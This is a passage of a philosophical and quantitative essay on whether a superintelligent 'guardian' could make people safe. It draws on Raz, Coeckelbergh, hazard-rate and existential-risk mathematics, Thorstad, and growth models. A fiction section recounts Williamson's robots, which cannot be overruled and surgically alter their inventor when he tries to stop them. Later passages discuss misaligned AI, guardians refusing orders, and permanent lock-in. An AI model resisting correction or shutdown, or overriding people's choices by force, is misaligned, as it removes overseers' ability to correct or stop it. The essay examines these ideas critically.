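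The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to guardians. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose you identify wild mushrooms correctly 95 percent of the time, and a guide is right 99.9 percent of the time. Over 1,000 mushrooms, you would make about 50 mistakes and the guide about one. You already have a reason to avoid poison, so you should follow the guide's advice, even if you don't understand the explanation. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, which might include whom to marry.

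Nearly everyone already has a reason not to murder or be murdered, so preventing violence suits Raz's account well. Rost worries that people must be able to judge an authority's record but might be unable to judge a superintelligence's, because it could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and could influence the measures people used. This seems too pessimistic about killings, which people can count before and after the guardian arrives if they keep their own records. But a good record can justify following the guardian only to a point, and it doesn't give people a way to stop if the record gets worse.

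### Whether technology removes vulnerability or changes it

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that any protector could make people invulnerable. In *Human Being @ Risk* (2013), he argues that in struggling against vulnerability, people create new vulnerabilities and also change themselves. *Review of Mark Coeckelbergh’s Human Being @ Risk* (Olson, 2013) lists some of his examples. Antibiotics cured infections but also led to resistant bacteria, and information technology exposed people to cybercrime.

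Coeckelbergh (2011) had made the same argument about cyborgs and uploaded minds in *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, claiming that they would remain highly vulnerable because they would still depend on other things and other people. The abstract compares our vulnerabilities to dragons and concludes that "we can never win that fight".

In a hypothetical case, a man has threatened to kill his former wife. A court orders him to wear an electronic tag, and a network warns her and the police whenever he comes near. Without the network, there would be a 10 percent chance that he attacks her within a year. The network prevents nine out of ten attacks, which leaves a 1 percent risk. But it also stores her location, which adds a 0.5 percent chance that he gets it from a leak or a corrupt employee and attacks her. Her total risk is about 1.5 percent, 85 percent lower than without the network.

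Coeckelbergh is right that her vulnerability has changed in kind. She now depends on batteries, phone masts and a company that could go bankrupt, as well as on the people who can see where she is. She may stop asking her neighbours to look out for her, and would then be in more danger when the network failed than she was before she had it. If 1,000 women in her position use the network, the expected number of attacks falls from 100 a year to 15, but one failure could expose all of them on the same night.

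Whether the thesis can be refuted depends on how strong it is. The weak version says only that every protective technology creates some new risk. That is enough to rule out perfect safety, but it is almost impossible to refute, because a determined critic can always find a risk. Even soap, for example, makes people depend on whoever supplies it.

A stronger version of the claim, that the new vulnerabilities are as bad as the old ones or worse, is false as a general rule. According to Lemmens (2014), in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, Coeckelbergh's book suggests that fighting vulnerabilities can even increase them. But around 1800 more than four children in ten died before the age of five, and today fewer than one in 25 do. Coeckelbergh would object that such statistics can't measure vulnerability, since they leave out how people experience their lives. They do leave that out, but far fewer parents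 now experience the loss of a child.

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, can therefore answer that trading one vulnerability for another is sometimes plainly good. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Since its eradication, most countries have stopped routine vaccination, so most people would have no immunity if someone released the virus from a laboratory. Hardly anyone would bring the disease back to remove this new vulnerability. One forum commenter on *Vulnerable Cyborgs* similarly doesn't care that most methods of achieving immortality wouldn't survive the Earth falling into a black hole.

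Coeckelbergh concludes that people should ask which changes in vulnerability they want. Olson objects that Coeckelbergh offers no standard for choosing, and suggests that transhumanist values such as Pearce's goal of reducing suffering might supply one. That standard would favour the tag network and the end of smallpox. It would also favour a perfectly kind master, so anyone who agrees with Pettit would also need to ask whether the protected people can restrain the protector and leave it.

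### Protection nobody can decline

Two works of fiction imagine machine protectors that nobody can leave. The stories help separate objections that are easy to confuse, but they are not evidence of how real machines would behave, because writers invented the behavior of the fictional ones.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in a small town with orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They forbid anything risky or do it themselves, and they use drugs or brain surgery on people who remain unhappy. Their inventor built them after a terrible war and made sure nobody could change their purpose. When he regrets this and tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. The main character then tells the robots he is perfectly happy, because he fears they will operate on him too.

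He would fail Pettit's eyeball test, but a survey would record him as satisfied. The inventor would also say he was satisfied, and he would mean it. An assessor can therefore learn little from people's approval of a protector that punishes discontent or can alter minds. The inventor's mistake is easy to make in good faith, since a lock that stops people from turning the robots into weapons also stops them from correcting the robots.

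If the robots let people refuse protection, a man could cook, box or climb mountains at his own risk, and much of the story's horror would disappear. Yudkowsky's rule against hurting people without their consent allows this. But no protector against violence can let everyone refuse everything, because a murderer would refuse to be restrained. People might decline protection from their own risks but still have to accept limits on what they do to others. At most, the population could have the power to change or end those limits collectively, and a guardian that no one could overrule would deny them that power.

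People have far more choice in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002. A computer gains control over physical reality and makes everyone immortal. People can have almost anything they want except permanent death. They can even choose to die violently, and the computer then restores them. One woman hates this life, and she and the computer's creator argue with the computer until it breaks down, leaving the two of them alone on an empty Earth.

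The computer avoids most of the complaints against Williamson's robots because it lets people take almost any risk they like. But it won't let them die, which shows that a protector can respect nearly every choice and still refuse the one that matters most to somebody. The ending raises the opposite problem, because two people manage to overrule the protector and everyone else loses their world without having a say.

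## Calculating how safe people would have to be over long periods

The computer in Williams's novel makes everyone immortal. Many people who hope for superintelligence also expect it to lengthen lives enormously, by stopping ageing or uploading people. Longer lives change what counts as safe, because a danger that is unlikely to strike someone in 80 years can be almost certain to strike someone who lives for 100,000.

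### How a small risk adds up

The hazard rate is the chance that a given harm happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. If a person's hazard rate for murder is *h* a year and never changes, they have a 1 − *h* chance of escaping murder for one year and a (1 − *h*)^*n* chance of escaping it for *n* years. The chance that someone murders them at some point in those *n* years is therefore:

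1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

The world's homicide rate was 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, which makes *h* 0.000051. Japan's rate is about 0.23 per 100,000. The table assumes that these rates never change and that nothing else kills people first.

| Length of life | Chance of murder at the world's rate | Chance of murder at Japan's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 years | 5% | 0.2% |
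| 10,000 years | 40% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 years | 99.4% | 21% |
| 1 million years | Almost certain | 90% |

For a million-year life to carry only a 1 percent risk of being murdered, the world's murder rate would have to fall about 5,000-fold, to roughly one killing a year for every 100 million people. With today's population, that would mean about 80 killings a year instead of 418,000.

"Perfectly safe" means little without a length of time. A man in Tokyo can reasonably call himself safe from murder today, but if he lived for a million years at the current murder rate, someone would probably kill him. Perfect safety also has to cover accidents. Road crashes kill about 15 in every 100,000 people a year, so someone who could die only in a road crash would have an even chance of dying within about 4,600 years.

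These figures assume that everyone faces the average risk, which exaggerates the danger to most people over long periods. Suppose half the population faces an annual murder rate of 10 per 100,000 and the other half a rate of 0.2, so that the average is still 5.1. Over 10,000 years, 63 percent of the first half and 2 percent of the second would be murdered. That is about 33 percent of the whole population, compared with 40 percent if everyone faced the average rate.

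If the rate changes over time, we can add up the rates for all the years to get a total, *H*, and the chance of the harm is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of how fast to develop AI, applies this formula to AI catastrophes. If today's homicide rate halved every century, *H* would grow by 0.0051 in the first century, half that in the next, and so on, and it would never exceed 0.0102. Even an immortal would then have only about a 1 percent chance of ever being murdered. So immortals could be fairly safe even if murder remained possible, but the rate would have to keep falling forever.

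### Risks to everyone at once

A long-lived person also faces the risk of a disaster that would kill everybody. A 1 percent chance of such a disaster each century would add about 10 deaths per 100,000 people to the average yearly risk, twice as much as murder does today.

Philosophers call an event an existential catastrophe if it wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. Such a catastrophe could be an act of violence, such as a war or a deliberately released plague, or a natural event, such as an asteroid impact. The same formula gives humanity's chance of avoiding all such catastrophes.

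| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries (a million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | Practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent a century, in his 2006 review of climate change. These figures are judgements, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The risk from natural dangers is easier to estimate because our species has survived them for about 300,000 years. Researchers have used that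 record to put the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01 percent a century. Nearly all the risk in the higher estimates therefore comes from people and their inventions.

### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the risk is now 20 percent a century can still expect a long future if they think it will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many planets produce a civilization that learns to make terrible weapons. Some set limits and pass safely through what he called "the time of perils", and others destroy themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord compares humanity to a young person whose strength has grown faster than their judgement, and hopes its judgement will catch up.

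In a newer version of this view, AI takes the place of human maturity. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the argument that an AI with the right goals would protect civilization from later threats and help it spread beyond the Earth, while an AI with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone or ruin their prospects. On this account, the danger is concentrated in the few years or decades when people build such systems.

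If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then fell to 0.01 percent per century, humanity would have about a 24 percent chance of surviving for a million years. If the risk never fell, humanity would have almost no chance of surviving that long.

### What one safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much depends on this fall in *High risk, low reward*. He began with a simple model by Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Each future century counts in proportion to the chance that humanity survives it. If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth 0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + 0.512*v* and so on, which adds up to 4*v*. In general, it is worth:

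*v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 0.1 percent a century, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose people halve the risk in this century only, from 20 percent to 10. The sum rises from 4*v* to 0.9*v* + 0.72*v* + 0.576*v* and so on, or 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's worth of value. If the risk were 2 percent in every century and they halved it to 1 percent in this one, the future's value would rise from 49*v* to 49.5*v*, the same gain. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* always adds *f* × *v*. A higher risk leaves more to cut, but it also makes people less likely to reach later centuries, and the two effects cancel out.

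Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's worth of value, *v*. That is still a lot, because *v* includes the lives of billions of people. But it is far less than what people have in mind when they say that preventing a catastrophe would save trillions of future lives.

Thorstad tried several ways to rescue the larger claim. Cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century adds only five-ninths of *v* if the risk starts at 20 percent. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps more. If the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60*v* at the same 20 percent risk. However, the cut would be worth about 75 million *v* if the risk were 0.2 percent, so a high risk still destroys most of the value.

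The best way to rescue the argument is to assume a time of perils, a period of high risk that eventually ends. The next table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 percent per century during that period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
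| 0.01% | 160*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

Reducing the risk is worth a lot only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. In one of Thorstad's examples, a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day of a single weekend has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted a year, the person would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might prefer to enjoy the time left.

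*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) adds that people often confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time. Even raising humanity's chance of surviving a million years from almost nothing to 1 percent would require an average risk of only about 0.05 percent per century for 10,000 centuries. Anyone who argues from the vast number of people who could live in the far future is therefore also predicting, often without saying so, that something will lower the risk and keep it low.

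### Whether superintelligence would bring the risk down

*High risk, low reward* sets AI aside as too large a subject for one paper, but its other arguments challenge the view that AI will end the danger. People usually think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful. Thorstad asks why the risk should fall if technology drives it and is still advancing rapidly.

Thorstad also doubts the other routes to safety. Settling Mars would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, and a superintelligence or an engineered virus could probably follow people to Mars. Colonies light years apart would be safer, but founding them would take far longer than two centuries. A more united humanity would care more about shared dangers, but Thorstad estimates that uniting the world would make reducing the risk at most 20 times as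 important to those in charge, since several governments are each already responsible for at least a twentieth of humanity. The required fall in risk, from 20 percent to 0.01 percent, is 2,000-fold. The comparison is weak, because governments that cared 20 times as much might cut the risk by more than 20 times, or by much less.

In a separate paper, Thorstad has questioned whether AI that improves AI would advance explosively. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, he argues that past progress in computer hardware took a growing amount of design effort. Bostrom had attributed the doubling of capacity every 18 months to roughly constant effort, and inferred that smarter designers would double it even faster. AI has improved very quickly since Thorstad wrote, so his argument is a poor reason to expect slow progress now. It also concerns speed more than safety.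 An AI that took centuries to surpass us could still make an excellent guardian, but the dangerous period would last longer. In the table's middle row, going from two dangerous centuries to ten cuts the value from 16*v* to 2.8*v*.

Greater intelligence might even raise the risk. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that humans are the only species whose way of life threatens its own existence, and contrasts them with horseshoe crabs, which have lasted 450 million years. But one species is very little evidence about intelligence in general, and horseshoe crabs are unrepresentative, since many unintelligent species have died out. Nielsen (2025) makes a stronger argument in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make terrible weapons, whether or not the AI goes out of control. If he is right, an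 AI that obeyed everybody would make the world more dangerous. It would reduce the risk only if it acted as a guardian, by refusing some orders or stopping other people from carrying them out.

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks advanced AI could do this. *Duration of the time of perils* lists his reasons for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. They include AI with the right goals blocking AI with the wrong ones, and local factories that could quickly rebuild what a disaster destroyed. He also suggests that the same AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman answers Thorstad's question about why the risk would fall by naming technologies that protect more than they endanger. But the police would have to stay reliable for all that time, and making them permanent would be a form of lock-in.

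Another reply is that the risk only needs some chance of falling. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it will drop to 0.01 percent after two centuries, and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16*v* on average, and nearly all of that value comes from the case where the risk drops. *Extinction risk and longtermism* supports this by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the far future completely, but it doesn't show that the risk is likely to drop, and someone deciding whether to accept a guardian needs to know how likely that is.

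The same article reports the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year was at least ten times too high. If we give 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent equal weight, humanity has an 18 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years, almost all of it from the lower figure. That makes the future look longer, but if the risk stays constant from century to century, cutting this century's total risk by a fraction *f* would still add only *f* × *v*, however high the risk is. Removing one danger of fixed size, however, would be worth more if the total risk were lower.

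### Buying safety with growth

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, offer a reason the risk could fall without a guardian. They treat safety as a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. Richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more for safety.

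In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, *A*. Society actually consumes a share of this, *x*, and gives up the rest to make itself safer, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for early detection of pandemics. The yearly hazard rate is a constant multiplied by:

*A*^α × *x*^β

α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share as before, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level and spend all the gains on safety, the share they consume, *x*, halves. The hazard is then multiplied by 2 × (½)², or one half.

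The best policy is to consume everything at first, while the risk rises, and later to give up more and more consumption, which makes the risk fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their simulation, which starts in 1949 and assumes a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year today, the risk starts to fall around the middle of this century and eventually halves about every 170 years. Humanity's chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever in this simulation is about 65 percent. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so this isn't a forecast.

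Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks in all future centuries add up to a finite total, and a falling risk isn't always enough to ensure that. If the risk per century goes 20, 10, 5, 2.5 percent and keeps halving, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of lasting forever. If it goes 20, 10, 6.7, 5 percent, so that the risk in century *n* is 20 percent divided by *n*, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 22 percent, and the chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods.

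Faster growth can lower the total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This reasoning applies to state risk, which comes from living with a dangerous technology, but it may not apply to transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. The examples below use invented figures.

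| Source of the danger | Chance of survival at normal speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons: 0.1% a year until a defence arrives after 200 years | 82% | 90% |
| 100 new inventions: 0.2% each | 82% | 82% |
| 100 new inventions: 0.2% each, but 0.4% if people rush | 82% | 67% |

Stopping all progress would be the worst choice in the first case, because the weapons would remain and no one would develop the defence. It would be the safest choice in the other two. In the revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But if rushing makes inventions riskier, growth can also be too fast.

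#### What the result depends on

The hopeful result needs several assumptions:

- Giving up consumption has to reduce the risk faster than new technology raises it (β must be greater than α).
- Each doubling of consumption has to cut the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Otherwise people never give up enough for the total risk to stay finite.
- Governments have to choose roughly the best policy.
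- Growth has to speed up safety measures along with dangers. If safety measures improve at a fixed pace, faster growth can turn a good chance of survival into none.

The first assumption is the hardest to check. In the original draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. Thorstad objected that the risk comes mainly from technology, rather than from consumption as in the draft. In the newer model, technology raises the risk directly, which addresses that objection. The change doesn't fully address his other objection, that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

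The assumption about governments is the least realistic. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, so a country with 4 percent of the world's people gets only about 4 percent of the benefit from paying for it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early draft, added that countries will spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

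*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an extinction risk that keeps rising with consumption. Even if the risk rises very slowly, it adds up without limit over time, so extinction is eventually certain in that model. Companies may also behave differently from a careful planner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to build AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can either raise or lower the chance of disaster.

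Slowing down may also delay a milestone less than people expect. Suppose progress is proportional to the computing power that a developer uses for research, and this power doubles every year. If the developer halved the share it used for research, it would reach a milestone that was three years away after about 3.9 years, according to a formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Whether the extra 11 months made the milestone safer would depend on how much safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured.

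*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the growth model about when safety deserves more resources. In its model, safety research becomes less valuable compared with serving customers as AI development goes on. One reason is that the model assumes the danger ends when a period of rapid AI progress ends, so there is less and less danger left to prevent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a finished superintelligence would be safe. If it weren't, the calculation would have to include the danger after that period.

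### Errors in the guardian itself

A guardian that removes many dangers could itself be dangerous. The people who build it might give it a flawed goal that nobody notices, or a fault might develop later. These two kinds of error have very different effects over long periods.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the guardian has a fatal flaw from the start, and that nothing can go wrong otherwise. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Now suppose the guardian starts out perfect but has a 0.1 percent chance in each century of developing a fatal fault. After 100 centuries, humanity's chance of survival is again about 90 percent. After 10,000 centuries, it is one in 22,000.

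Error correction could make later faults extremely rare, but it would not remove a flaw that was there from the start. The guardian could not be sure of finding such a flaw by examining itself, since it would judge its goals by those same goals. It might also allow a disastrous physics experiment because its theory was wrong, or meet something stronger from another part of the galaxy. Nobody knows how to reduce these risks to zero, and even a tiny constant risk makes disaster almost certain over a long enough time.

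People could check within a few years whether the guardian had cut murder 5,000-fold, because they would have evidence from billions of separate lives. That method would not work for the risk of a failure that would kill everyone, because each year provides only one test. They would need about 300 million years without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below one in 100 million a year. They would have to decide whether to trust the guardian long before then, based on their understanding of how it worked.
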